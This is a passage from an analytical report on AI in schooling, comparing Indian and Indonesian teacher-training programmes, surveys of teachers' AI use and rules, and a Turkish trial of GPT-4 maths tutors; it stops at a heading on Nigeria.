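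A teacher who attended one of each would have 15 hours of training on computational thinking and AI together, while a pupil in Class 6 gets 20 hours on AI alone. The comparison is a little unfair because teachers already have general skills, and a good mathematics teacher may need very little help with the puzzles. The difference is more worrying for a computer teacher, especially one who trained on spreadsheets and programming and now has to lead a debate about fairness.

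The district workshops do give teachers a chance to speak. CBSE calls them "deliberations" and wants teachers to share good practice and learn from each other, but "within the ambit of Board's curriculum". A teacher can explain what worked when she taught the chapter on symmetry. But if she thinks Class 3 is too early, there is no obvious way for that view to reach somebody who can act on it.

CBSE has also run 1,163 sessions of a one-day course on using AI in the classroom. The course covers AI tools for teaching and assessment and the problems they bring, which is a different subject from the new curriculum. It comes closer to what Cambridge means by professional learning.

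The skills ministry's SOAR programme (Skilling for AI Readiness) includes a 45-hour module for teachers, three times as long as the 15 hours above, that covers the basics of AI, generative AI and ethics, according to SuperKalam (2026), an exam-coaching service that summarised a government release from August. Finding 45 hours in a teacher's year is difficult, and whether her school gives her the time may matter as much as the quality of the module.

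NCERT is preparing teachers for its revised textbooks through cascade training, in which a few people train others, who then train the rest. In autumn 2026 it put more than 100 "master trainers" through a five-day course (Lalitha, 2026, *NCERT trains 100-plus master trainers to prepare teachers for revised textbooks*). The course covered the textbooks in general, but the new books for Classes 3 to 8 include elements of computational thinking and AI. A cascade can reach many teachers quickly. If each of 100 trainers teaches 50 people and each of those teaches another 50, the course reaches 250,000 teachers in two steps. However, the last teachers may be taught something quite different from what the first trainers learned.

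In November the government began to try online training, a still cheaper option. Amar Ujala's *अब घर बैठे शिक्षक भी एआई में होंगे दक्ष* (2026) (roughly, "now teachers too will become skilled in AI from home") reports a pilot in six states, including Uttar Pradesh, with a certificate at the end. The newspaper links the pilot to a figure of one million (10 lakh) teachers. IIT Madras appears to be involved in this too. Its staff led the curriculum committee, and it helped NCERT with the module for Classes 9 to 12. Relying on one capable institution helps consistency, but a small group of engineers may be shaping what both pupils and their teachers learn about AI.

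### Indonesia's elective and its decree

Indonesia, by contrast, made coding and AI an elective through a 2025 ministerial regulation, so each school can decide whether to offer it. In early October 2026, Abdul Mu'ti, the minister for primary and secondary education, said that only 25% of schools teach it, from Grade 5 to the end of secondary school, according to Harian Jogja's *Mendikdasmen Ungkap Baru 25 Persen Sekolah Ajarkan Coding* (2026). He wants more pupils to study technology, as Jawa Pos' *Kemendikdasmen Berharap Pembelajaran Coding dan AI Kian Masif* (2026) reports.

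Whether 25% is disappointing depends on why the other schools have stayed out. Some may lack a teacher or computers, while others may have considered the subject and decided that reading matters more for their pupils. The minister's percentage doesn't separate these groups, though they call for different responses. A ministry can train a teacher for a school that lacks one, but it would have to persuade or overrule a school that has decided against the subject.

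Indian schools in the CBSE system must teach computational thinking in mathematics lessons, whether or not their staff like the idea. Indonesian schools have more influence because the subject is an elective, which they can refuse to offer, at least for now. That decision may belong to the head rather than the teachers, though, and because schools can only accept or refuse the elective, it doesn't help teachers who think the subject is worthwhile but badly designed.

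The joint decree of March 2026, by contrast, applies nationally. Seven ministers signed it and are answerable for it, but their signatures do not show who drafted the text or which teachers the ministers listened to.

The decree also affects the elective. If it bans chatbots for all schoolchildren, as RRI reported, a teacher of coding and AI in Surabaya would have a class of sixteen-year-olds who chose to study AI but may not use chatbots, its best-known example. She could show them printed chatbot answers with the mistakes left in, which might even be a better lesson than letting them all use a chatbot, but they couldn't find the mistakes themselves by experiment. If Asia Education Review's milder account is right, she can probably do more. Teachers of the elective would have been useful to consult before the ministers signed the decree.

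Indonesia's training programme is larger than CBSE's. The ministry's 2026 programme has places for more than 361,000 teachers and other school staff, according to ANTARA News' *Ministry targets 361,000 teachers for coding, AI training in 2026* (2026). Teachers can also access the training through Ruang GTK, an online channel in the ministry's education app (SINDOnews, *Kemendikdasmen Buka Akses Pelatihan AI dan Coding untuk Guru melalui Ruang GTK*, 2026).

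The figure of 361,000 may overstate how many teachers will learn about AI, because the programme combines coding and AI with "deep learning". In Indonesian education policy, this term means a philosophy of teaching that aims to make learning conscious, meaningful and joyful, rather than the computing technique behind chatbots. It need not involve computers, so a teacher who takes only that part of the programme would count towards the 361,000 without learning anything about AI. The figure also counts places on the programme, some of which may not be filled.

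The ministry's results for 2025 are clearer, though it counted schools rather than teachers for its training in coding and AI. That training reached 53,000 schools, against a target of 55,000. The separate deep learning training involved 133,391 teachers and 52,809 principals.

Nunuk Suryani, the ministry's director general for teachers, wants teachers' existing local groups to lead innovation in the regions. Indonesia has working groups for primary teachers and forums for teachers of each secondary subject, which meet whether or not the ministry has a new programme. In ANTARA's account of her plans, these groups pass the ministry's ideas to teachers, though they could just as easily take teachers' complaints to the ministry.

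### How long the training would take

According to the official figure, India's CBSE trained more than 10,000 teachers in its AI curriculum between 2019 and early 2026, an average of about 1,400 a year. For Indonesia, the best figure is that training reached 53,000 schools in 2025.

If the 53,000 schools are the same ones that now teach the subject, the minister's figure of 25% implies that Indonesia has about 212,000 schools at the relevant levels, with 159,000 still to reach. The 53,000 schools and those now teaching the subject surely differ somewhat, but the estimate is good enough for this purpose. The table uses round numbers for working teachers, about ten million in India and three million in Indonesia.

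| Goal | Still to train | Yearly rate | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: one AI teacher in each of the 18,839 CBSE schools that offer it from Class 6 | about 8,800 teachers | 1,400 | 6 |
| India: one million teachers | 990,000 teachers | 1,400 | about 700 |
| India: every schoolteacher | almost 10 million teachers | 1,400 | about 7,000 |
| Indonesia: every school at the relevant levels | 159,000 schools | 53,000 | 3 |
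| Indonesia: every schoolteacher | 3 million teachers | 361,000 places | 8 to 9 |

The 7,000-year figure shows that the old method cannot simply grow into a national programme. It is not a forecast, because CBSE never set out to train every teacher in India, and its 10,000 teachers were learning to teach an optional subject. According to DT Next, more than 9,000 teachers took part in CBSE's training for all its skill subjects in 2025–26. Even if all of them had studied AI, training a million teachers at that rate would take about 110 years.

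During the pandemic CBSE trained more than 550,000 teachers in online teaching, according to its draft replies to Parliament. That is 55 times as many as it has trained in AI, so the slow rate of AI training reflects priorities and methods more than any fixed limit. The one-day courses also add to the AI total. If 50 teachers attended each of the 1,163 sessions, which is only a guess, CBSE has given about 58,000 teachers at least a day on AI. To reach a million teachers in two years, the new online pilot would have to train 500,000 a year, about 350 times the old average. An online course could plausibly do that, but workshops could not.

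The Indonesian figures look better partly because the goal is easier. Reaching a school may mean training one of its teachers, who may move to another school the following year. The three-year estimate also assumes that the remaining schools are as easy to reach as the first 53,000, which is unlikely because schools with an interested teacher and a working computer room probably came forward first. For every teacher to attend, the ministry would have to fill all 361,000 places each year with people who had not come before and who all chose the part about AI.

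Both calculations count attendance and don't measure the quality of the training. Controlled trials are needed to find out which kinds of training change teaching. But the calculations do show how much time a recommendation to invest in professional learning involves. Training ten million Indian teachers would take 150 million hours at 15 hours each, or 450 million at the 45 hours of the SOAR module. Either someone else has to teach their classes during the training, or the teachers have to give up their holidays, as the Indian ministry's plan for summer training already required.

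### Lessons without computers

Indian officials have designed much of the new material so schools can teach it without equipment. CBSE describes its curriculum as "largely unplugged", meaning pupils work with paper, puzzles and discussion. Teachers can also run the activities in NCERT's module for older pupils with or without digital devices, according to The New Indian Express' *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026).

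Teaching without computers works well for computational thinking. A grid puzzle is no worse on paper, and a village school with an unreliable power supply can teach it as well as a private school in Mumbai. It works less well for AI itself. Pupils can discuss deepfakes using printed photographs, but the ones they meet will mostly be videos. They can read that a chatbot sounds confident when it is wrong, but that is less convincing than seeing it happen. Parts of the curriculum also involve computers. One of CBSE's stated competencies for Classes 3 to 5 includes file management and coding with Scratch, a program in which children build instructions from coloured blocks, and it is hard to see how a school could teach those properly without a computer.

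The unplugged design has also made it easier to avoid the question of money. In its draft replies, CBSE says that the curriculum needs no costly devices or new teachers, since existing teachers will include the material in existing subjects, and that it has therefore proposed no cost estimate and no mechanism for evaluation. Omitting the estimate is optimistic, because handbooks and training cost money even if devices don't. Low cost is also no reason to omit evaluation, because an inexpensive curriculum can still fail, and without an evaluation the ministry will have trouble finding out whether it has.

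Access to equipment is largely outside CBSE's responsibility. When a member of Parliament asked about the digital divide in rural areas, CBSE's draft answer was that the matter did not pertain to CBSE. According to SuperKalam, the states are responsible for AI and robotics laboratories in their own schools. CBSE does require its schools to have adequate digital infrastructure for pupils who take AI as a subject. This protects those pupils but may keep poorer schools from offering the subject.

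A member of Parliament asked whether the government had assessed differences between urban schools and rural and tribal ones in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, in devices, AI tools and trained teachers. CBSE's skill education department had done no such study. It reported that in the state, which has well over 100 million people, 182 schools offered AI in Classes 9 and 10, 25 offered it in Classes 11 and 12, and 521 teachers had trained in AI since 2024. The figures don't show where the 182 schools are, but probably few are in tribal districts.

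Indonesia handles the same problem by making the subject an elective. A school without computers or a connection can leave it out, so nobody has to pretend to teach it, but the gap between schools then becomes a gap in what their pupils know. India's approach gives every pupil in a CBSE school some teaching about AI, though in the poorest schools this may be only a few extra mathematics puzzles. Neither approach helps much if an English teacher in either country wants a chatbot that comments on drafts, because both concern lessons about AI rather than working tools for teachers.

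Infrastructure also affects teachers' training. Both governments are moving training online because it is the only cheap way to reach large numbers of teachers. Those with the worst internet connections will find the training hardest to complete, and they often work in the schools with the fewest other resources.

### What officials have said, and whether Cambridge influenced them

Ministers in both countries mostly talk about pupils. At the Indian launch, Jayant Chaudhary, a junior education minister, said children should be thoughtful creators of AI and not passive users. Pralhad Joshi, who has since become education minister, said on 1 September that textbooks and curricula must keep up with technology so that young people can use AI confidently and responsibly, according to News On AIR's *AI is becoming increasingly integrated into society with each passing year* (2026). These aims are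 close to Cambridge's demand for critical AI literacy, at least in general wording.

Officials nearer to the classroom give teachers more attention. CBSE told schools in its webinar that the success of the curriculum "rests on the teacher". In Jakarta, Nunuk said she wanted the new approach to reach classrooms and not remain a concept on paper. Both statements treat teachers as the people a policy depends on after others have made it. This view fits easily with Cambridge's second demand, for investment in professional learning, but not with its first, that teachers should help to make the policy.

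In Indonesia, the first demand has received some coverage outside The Jakarta Post. On 7 October, *Hadapi Tantangan AI di Sektor Pendidikan, Pemerintah Didorong Berinvestasi Pada Profesionalitas Guru* (Pratiwi, 2026) reported a call for the government to strengthen teachers' professionalism and for teachers and pupils to help govern technology in schools. This is close to the Cambridge position, which also includes the unusual idea of involving pupils.

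Later events in India and Indonesia do not appear to be responses to the Cambridge report. Within seven weeks of its publication, India had a new AI module for older pupils and an online training pilot for teachers, but its plans were older. Kumar had announced in May that NCERT was writing AI textbooks for Classes 9 to 12, and the government's push to train teachers had begun by December 2025. In Indonesia, the minister, Mu'ti, said publicly that too few schools taught the subject. He gave his 25% figure on 3 October, two days after Cambridge published and before the Indonesian coverage, while promoting a subject that his own ministry had created.

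Both governments were already spending money on training and putting AI into the curriculum when Cambridge recommended that they do so. They could meet two of the three demands by carrying on as before, perhaps with longer courses, but the third would require something new. CBSE still has to translate its curriculum and will presumably revise it after the first year, so it could start by adding a few Class 3 teachers who have used the curriculum to the committee. Indonesia's ministers could ask teachers of the AI elective which uses of a chatbot the decree should allow.

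## What teachers say about AI, training and rules

Most teachers in recent surveys already use AI, and many want clearer rules and more useful training. Few surveys include a question about whether teachers want to help write the rules, as the Cambridge report recommends, so their views on that are much harder to judge. The best samples also come from the United States and Britain rather than India or Indonesia.

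### India and Indonesia

QS I-GAUGE's *AI integration in school education* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that 91% of Indian teachers want clear rules for pupils' use of AI. QS I-GAUGE rates Indian schools and universities and has links to QS, the London company. Free Press Journal and Telangana Today's *Only 13 per cent schools achieve system-wide AI integration in India* (2026) carried the same news agency story about the report, so they count as one source.

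The survey was voluntary, and 1,209 teachers in 71 schools answered. EducationWorld's *QS I-GAUGE launches nationwide AI adoption survey for educators* says the aim was to produce national-level data, but 71 schools cannot represent the more than a million in the country, especially if those that took part were already interested in AI. The sample is also effectively smaller for some questions, because an average of 17 teachers answered per school. For example, 88% of teachers say their leadership regards AI as vital, but many of them may be describing the same head.

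The headline figure, that 13% of Indian schools have advanced AI integration, is probably a share of teachers rather than schools. QS I-GAUGE sorted the answers into seven stages, with 5% at the pilot stage. No number of schools out of 71 rounds to 5%, since three would be 4% and four would be 6%. Teachers at the same school may have disagreed about its stage.

The 91% support for clear rules is unsurprising, since almost nobody would oppose them in principle. A teacher who wants chatbots banned from essays and one who wants written permission to use them would both agree that schools need to set limits. On training, 86% said their school was prepared to offer structured professional development, but they may not have received any.

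Teachers in government schools seem to have similarly mixed feelings. The New Indian Express's *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026) reports that 86% of teachers who said AI made them more effective also worried that students could become over-dependent on it. Teachers can reasonably want to use AI to plan lessons while limiting how their pupils use it.

Constantin reports that 95% of Indonesian university students surveyed in 2025 used generative AI, compared with 67% in Britain and the United States. This suggests that most new Indonesian teachers will soon have used chatbots before they start work. The figure doesn't show how current teachers use them, which the seven ministers would have needed to know when they restricted pupils' use.

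### English teachers in 2023

Cambridge and the British Council both surveyed English teachers around the world in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so their results are now mainly useful as a baseline.

Cambridge surveyed teachers online in July and August of that year, asking how often they used generative AI "in your role as a teacher". *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Language Education* reports that 71% of the 386 who completed the survey said at least once a month, and the other 29% said never. About a third of the sample taught adults, so not all were schoolteachers.

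Of the teachers in Cambridge's sample, 63% worked in private institutions, and private-sector teachers answered some of the questions more positively. The sample may therefore have overstated AI use even at the time. If, for example, 75% of private teachers and 50% of public ones used AI, the rate would be 66% in a sample with Cambridge's mix but 55% in a country where only a fifth of teachers work in the private sector.

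The British Council's *Artificial intelligence and English language teaching* had a larger sample but defined AI more loosely, counting language learning apps, speech recognition and virtual reality as AI tools. In its survey, 24% of teachers said they used no AI tools, but only 18% said they used AI for none of the listed tasks, such as creating materials or correcting students' English. So at least some teachers must have said both that they used no AI tools and that they used AI for a task. That is understandable when it's unclear what counts as AI, and it's a reason not to compare the British Council's figures too closely with Cambridge's.

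Many of the British Council's teachers felt they had not had enough training, a complaint that teachers still make.

### How many use AI now

In a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, around 80% said they used AI regularly, double the share a year earlier. Bett, which runs an education technology trade show, published the poll in August 2026, and Illingworth (2026) describes it in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*.

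American estimates vary more. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, estimates that 85% of teachers used AI in class in the 2024–25 school year. Ash and Senseman (2026), in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, cite research in which six in ten teachers used AI for work and three in ten used it at least weekly. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of 360 studies of AI in schools, lists a survey by Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lesson materials, that put use at 80%.

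Much of this variation comes from what each survey counted as use.

| Who answered | When | Sponsor or publisher | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 English teachers, 70 countries | July–August 2023 | Cambridge | Generative AI in their work as a teacher, at least monthly | 71% |
| 1,348 English teachers, 118 countries and territories | 2023 | British Council | Any AI tool, including language apps | 76% |
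| 806 US teachers | 2024–25 school year | Center for Democracy & Technology | At least one use from a list | 85% |
| 11,350 users of Teachers Pay Teachers | 2026 | Teachers Pay Teachers | Generative AI in the classroom, even once or twice | 80% |
| 1,033 UK teachers | 2026 | Bett | Regular use of AI | About 80% |

The two 80% figures measure different things. In the marketplace's survey, the 80% combines the 23% of teachers who used generative AI regularly, the 35% who used it occasionally and the 22% who had tried it once or twice. For a ministry estimating how many teachers would notice a ban, the 23% is more relevant.

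Teachers who use AI aren't necessarily enthusiastic about it. Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) describes "rapidly fading enthusiasm" among the British teachers whose use had doubled. American opinion seemed to be moving the other way a year earlier. Educators for Excellence (2025), an organisation of American teachers, found that the share who thought AI could transform teaching and learning had risen from 14% to 30% in a year. These surveys come from different countries and years, so both could be right. Enthusiasm might also rise when teachers first try AI and fall once they have marked many essays that their pupils may not have written.

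### Training: how much, and in what

AI training has become more common among American teachers. In surveys by the trade newspaper Education Week, listed by aiEDU, the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% in early 2026. By then, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% had ongoing training, which is closer to what Cambridge and the OECD mean by professional learning. aiEDU warns that Education Week hasn't published enough about its methods to show that the three surveys are comparable, but the decline is plausible.

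Small changes in wording can change survey results a lot. In the 2023–24 school year, 80% of American teachers reported formal training on their school's policies for generative AI, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. A year later, the same organisation asked whether teachers had received any training from their school or district on the rules for their own use of AI in class, and 48% said yes. The share of teachers with training surely didn't fall that much in a year. The later question was narrower in one respect and the sample was different, so people can choose figures that show either progress or decline.

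Teachers who have had training may still not have had enough. *Students Have Outpaced Adults in AI Adoption* (2026), by the education non-profit Project Tomorrow, presents results from a 2025 survey in which only 15% of American teachers said that their school or district provided adequate professional development on AI. The 74, an education news site, reports that 7,127 teachers took part. Project Tomorrow also compares teachers' confidence with students', but it asked the two groups different questions. It found that 13% of teachers were very confident using AI to support learning, and that 68% of students were familiar with AI, which a student could be after using ChatGPT only twice.

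In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty school districts in the United States trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to figures from the research organisation RAND reported in K-12 Dive. Such a gap would matter even more in India, where states differ enormously in what they can afford.

What teachers learn in the training gets less attention than how many attend. Laird and colleagues asked American teachers which topics their training or information on AI had covered:

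| Topic | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| How to use AI tools effectively | 29% |
| What AI is and how it works | 25% |
| General risks, such as bias and inaccuracy | 22% |
| How to detect AI-generated work | 18% |
| How to check AI systems, such as grades they assign | 17% |
| What to do when a tool goes wrong | 14% |
| What to do if AI harms a pupil's well-being | 11% |

Cambridge wants teachers to engage critically with AI as well as use it, and the table supports its case, because the topics that would help with this are mostly in the lower half. But the researchers also asked teachers what training should include, and the teachers' top three topics were using the tools effectively, detecting AI-generated work and responding to suspected misuse. General risks were among the top three for students and parents, but not for teachers.

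A ministry that let teachers design their own training might therefore get a course on writing prompts and catching cheats, so this is another way Cambridge's recommendations could conflict. Teachers have good reasons for choosing these topics. They have to mark the essays, and Tench and colleagues found that 74% of teachers who had faced a dilemma over AI described something related to cheating. Training that starts with a suspicious essay and goes on to explain how a chatbot produced it might satisfy both sides.

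Some teachers have little interest in AI training. In an Education Week survey of 651 American teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn about integrating AI into their teaching and another 24% were only slightly eager. Cambridge's recommendation to invest in training may still be right for these teachers, but a ministry can't assume they would attend voluntarily.

### How clear the rules are

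The strongest recent evidence on rules comes from a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers, conducted for the Walton Family Foundation between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Gallup recruited the teachers from a panel randomly selected to represent public school teachers nationwide. Ash and Senseman report that 18% had received formal guidance (written policies or official advice) on using AI for at least one of ten work tasks. Another 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared habits, and 34% had none.

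*Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) leads with the 82% of teachers who had no formal guidance, though two-thirds had some guidance, formal or informal. An informal conversation may be enough in a small school with a sensible head, but it is less useful to a new teacher who missed it.

Most teachers (58%) had no guidance on using AI for grading, which is surprising because a grading mistake can damage a pupil's prospects. Among those who had guidance, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged them, 36% said it encouraged them and 10% said it discouraged them.

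Gallup asked about teachers' own use of AI, while the Indian figure of 91% concerns pupils' use. A school can have a strict policy on pupils using AI for homework but none on whether teachers may upload that homework to a chatbot for marking. Project Tomorrow found that 69% of American teachers want clear AI guidelines to be a top priority for school and district leaders, but the finding doesn't specify whose use the guidelines should cover.

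The figure that 6% of American teachers call their school's AI policy clear is the furthest removed from its original source and the least reliable. Constantin took it from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives it in two forms. In the summary of the education chapter, 6% of teachers say their schools' policies are clear. In the body, an unnamed "teacher survey" found that only 6% of schools had "clear, comprehensive policies", which is a stricter standard because a policy can be clear about essays without covering anything else. The surrounding links lead to research by several organisations, but the text doesn't identify which one ran the survey, when it did so, or how many teachers took part.

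Constantin then changed the figure again by applying the 6% only to teachers in schools that have a policy. If about half of schools have one, according to the AI Index, then about 3% of all teachers would have a clear policy under Constantin's version, whereas if the 6% refers to all teachers, about 12% of those in schools with a policy would find it clear.

In a 2025 survey by Educators for Excellence, just under a quarter of American teachers called their school's AI policy very clear. That share is still low, though it is about four times the widely cited 6%. Most American teachers probably do lack a clear policy, but the 6% figure is not a reliable guide to how many.

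Clear rules may not make teachers happy, either. Some of the educators Tench and colleagues interviewed felt limited by their school's AI policy, whether it encouraged or restricted AI. The interviews included only 12 educators, so they can't show how common this feeling is. But it suggests that some teachers want room for judgement, which a clear rule written by somebody else can take away.

### How many were asked

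Far fewer surveys cover whether anyone asked teachers for their views. The clearest figure comes from the United States, where 72% of teachers said in 2023–24 that their school had asked for their input on policies for students' use of generative AI, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

That is a high figure, but it doesn't show that teachers already have the say that Cambridge wants for them. The question was about their school, not their state or national government, and it covered only whether they were asked for input. Measuring influence would require asking teachers whether their comments changed the policy and, if not, whether anybody told them why.

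Governments sometimes ask teachers directly for their views. aiEDU describes listening sessions that Pennsylvania's education department sponsored on five university campuses and online between March and June 2026. Teachers and administrators could attend for free and earn professional development credits. aiEDU warns against treating such events as evidence of what teachers generally think, because participants choose to come. They can still raise problems that survey designers would not have thought of.

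Teachers may also have no chance to object to a new tool. In a survey by Laird and colleagues, 24% of American teachers said that AI had been added automatically to an education tool they already used. The Cambridge report recommends that teachers take part in procurement, but these additions may not have involved a new purchase. A panel of teachers could have approved a harmless reading app in 2022 and found a chatbot in it in 2025. Teachers' involvement would have to cover updates as well as purchases.

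### Whether AI saves teachers time

Survey findings differ most on time, partly because the surveys measure different things. In the British poll, 51% of teachers who used AI said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours. Illingworth reports that 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, adds that one in ten said AI had increased their workload.

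These answers are compatible. A teacher who plans Monday's lesson in ten minutes instead of forty may spend the other thirty giving better feedback. She works the same hours, but the work may feel lighter and the lessons may be better. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* also reports that the freed time goes into other work. Whether that counts as saving time depends on whether the aim is better teaching or a shorter week.

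The percentages also apply only to teachers who use AI. Since about 80% do, roughly 41% of all UK teachers report a lighter workload because of AI, and 28% report shorter hours. If each of that 28% saved an hour a week, the average for the whole profession would fall by only 17 minutes, so it isn't surprising that working hours have barely changed. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high*, reports a government survey in which teachers still worked nearly 50 hours a week on average and workload was stable over the year. This counts against the idea that AI has already solved the workload problem, though it doesn't show that AI saves no time.

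Teachers were less positive in *AI isn't saving teachers time* (2026), by Up Learn, a company that sells online courses. More than half said that checking AI's output took more time than AI saved. In Laird and colleagues' US survey, only a minority of teachers said using AI was more time-consuming than helpful, and those who used it least were the most likely to say so. Teachers may get faster with practice, or those who found AI slow may have stopped using it, but a single survey can't show which.

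Most questions about time also leave out the work that pupils' use of AI creates. Seventy-one percent of American teachers said it had given them the extra burden of working out whether students had done their own work. A teacher could save an hour on worksheets, lose it checking essays for AI use, and still truthfully report that AI saves her time on worksheets. Self-reports are also a poor way to measure hours, and controlled trials can do better.

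### Who answers and who pays

Voluntary surveys about AI are likely to attract teachers who care about AI. Suppose that 40% of teachers use it and that users are twice as likely as non-users to respond. About 57% of respondents will then be users, however large the sample. Teachers who strongly dislike AI may also be keen to respond, so these surveys can overestimate or underestimate use.

Surveys that select people at random reduce this problem, but they are expensive and less common. Among its 360 studies, aiEDU counts 81 such surveys and 186 that used volunteers or other non-random samples. Gallup's survey used a random sample, but the QS I-GAUGE, 2023 Cambridge and Teachers Pay Teachers surveys did not.

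Sponsors can influence a survey's results without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask, what to ask and which answer to put in the headline. Teachers Pay Teachers, which sells materials made by teachers, surveyed its own users and reports that only 7% of educators think AI alone could replace the materials they used to make or buy. An Indian company that was building AI tools for teachers published *The Future of Education with AI* (2025), which draws on more than 500 educators and presents AI as a way to reduce burnout and support every learner. QS I-GAUGE has a milder interest. Two days after its survey came out, it opened a two-day conference in Gujarat on the same subject, the *National Summit on AI in Indian Education* (2026), where a finding that schools were unready would probably have been welcome.

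Weighting can also affect survey results. Microsoft's 2026 survey of educators in six countries, which did not include India or Indonesia, found that 53% lacked formal AI training. aiEDU points out that Microsoft weighted its global results by estimates of each country's education spending, so answers from countries that spend more counted for more.

Sponsored surveys are still worth considering, and a finding that goes against the sponsor's interest is more credible. Bett depends on companies that sell technology to schools, yet the poll it published shows that most teachers who use AI don't work any less. The shortage of adequate training is also more credible because a non-profit, a newspaper and a software company all found some form of it, although all three have some reason to draw attention to the subject.

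Even with a good sample, a survey can only show what teachers do, want and lack, not whether pupils would learn more if teachers got what they wanted. Among American teachers trained in their school's AI rules, 86% found the training helpful. A teacher might say that because the course was well organised or helped her avoid an argument with a parent, even if her pupils' English did not improve. To find out whether the pupils learned more, researchers would have to compare them with pupils of similar teachers who had not taken the course.

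## What controlled trials show about teachers' input and training

Randomised controlled trials can in principle show whether pupils learn more when teachers shape or guide an AI tool. Researchers randomly assign people, classes or schools to a programme or a comparison group, so later differences between the groups probably come from the programme. The trials so far suggest that teachers' input can make a chatbot less harmful and perhaps more useful, but hardly any separate the effect of that input from the effects of the tool's other features. Coaching teachers in their own classrooms has a better record than sending them on courses.

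Trials of tools and training do not test whether it helps to have teachers on policy committees. A maths teacher may be excellent at predicting her pupils' mistakes but have nothing useful to say about data contracts, or the reverse. To test Cambridge's first demand, researchers would need something like a lottery to decide which districts put teachers on the committees that write their AI rules. They could then compare the districts' rules and what pupils learned under them.

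### How to read an effect size

Researchers usually report results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If pupils who used a tool average 54 marks out of 100, the comparison group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four marks would give an effect size of 0.4, so a gain can look large because the pupils were similar to begin with.

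*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), cites a review by Evans and Yuan of education trials in low- and middle-income countries, which found a median effect of 0.10 on test scores overall and 0.14 on reading. An effect of 0.2 is good by that standard.

### A plain chatbot against one with teachers' notes

The best-known trial of teachers' input took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 pupils access to different kinds of help in maths. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI.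 Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

Only the practice period differed between the groups. The comparison classes worked with their textbooks and notes. Other classes also had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to tutor the pupil through the problem. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with much longer instructions. For these instructions, teachers supplied correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and advice on responding to each. The researchers added a rule that the chatbot should give hints and never the full solution.

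The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the scores and their spread, from which the effect sizes below are calculated. The comparison classes averaged 28 out of 100 during practice and 32 on the exam.

| Group | Practice, with AI | Effect size | Exam, without AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher | +0.48 | 5.4 points lower | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher | +1.26 | 0.4 points lower | −0.01 |

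Pupils with the plain chatbot did better than the comparison group while they had it, but scored 17% lower on the exam they took without it. With GPT Tutor, the version that had the teachers' notes and the hints rule, this harm almost disappeared, but pupils still learned no more than those with a textbook. Allowing for the margin of error, the GPT Tutor result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.08.

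Pupils who used GPT Base had learned less but didn't think so, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had not. A ministry that evaluated a chatbot by asking pupils whether it helped would have approved both versions.

### Which part of the tool made the difference

Bastani and colleagues attribute the gap in practice scores between the two chatbots to the teachers' notes on each problem. The design doesn't quite support this, because GPT Tutor also had the hints rule. A fourth group with the hints rule but no teachers' notes would have separated the effects of the notes and the rule.

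Indirect evidence suggests that copying explains the loss on the exam better than misinformation does. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. If pupils had learned faulty methods from it, they should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched the ones where its reasoning most often failed. The researchers found no sign of this, and the most common message from pupils amounted to "What is the answer?" The hints rule, which makes copying difficult, probably prevented much of the loss.

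The teachers' solutions still mattered, because a tutor that gets half the problems wrong can't give reliable hints about them. These solutions have lost value since 2023 because current models rarely fail at high-school maths. The teachers' knowledge of pupils may have kept more of its value. One problem asks for the line through a given point parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and its notes cover pupils who think the slope is 2. Teachers who have often marked that mistake know why pupils make it. Pupils are presumably more tempted to copy now that the answers are nearly always right.

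*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports another experiment, with 274 participants in four areas of maths. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and about 2% with no help. ChatGPT's hints did slightly better than the tutors', but the difference was not statistically significant. "Equivalent" is too strong, because a sample of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Still, the result doesn't suggest that a ministry should pay teachers to write hints from scratch.

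The Turkish trial was also a case of co-design, at least for a few teachers. Özge Kabakcı, a maths teacher who had headed the school's maths department, led the work on the materials and co-wrote the paper. A second teacher helped as a part-time research assistant. Preparing materials on a larger scale would take considerable work. If 57 problems cover 15% of a term's maths in three grades, the whole term would need about 380, each with solutions and likely mistakes. Other subjects, such as physics and English, would need their own materials.

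### Teachers in the room in Nigeria

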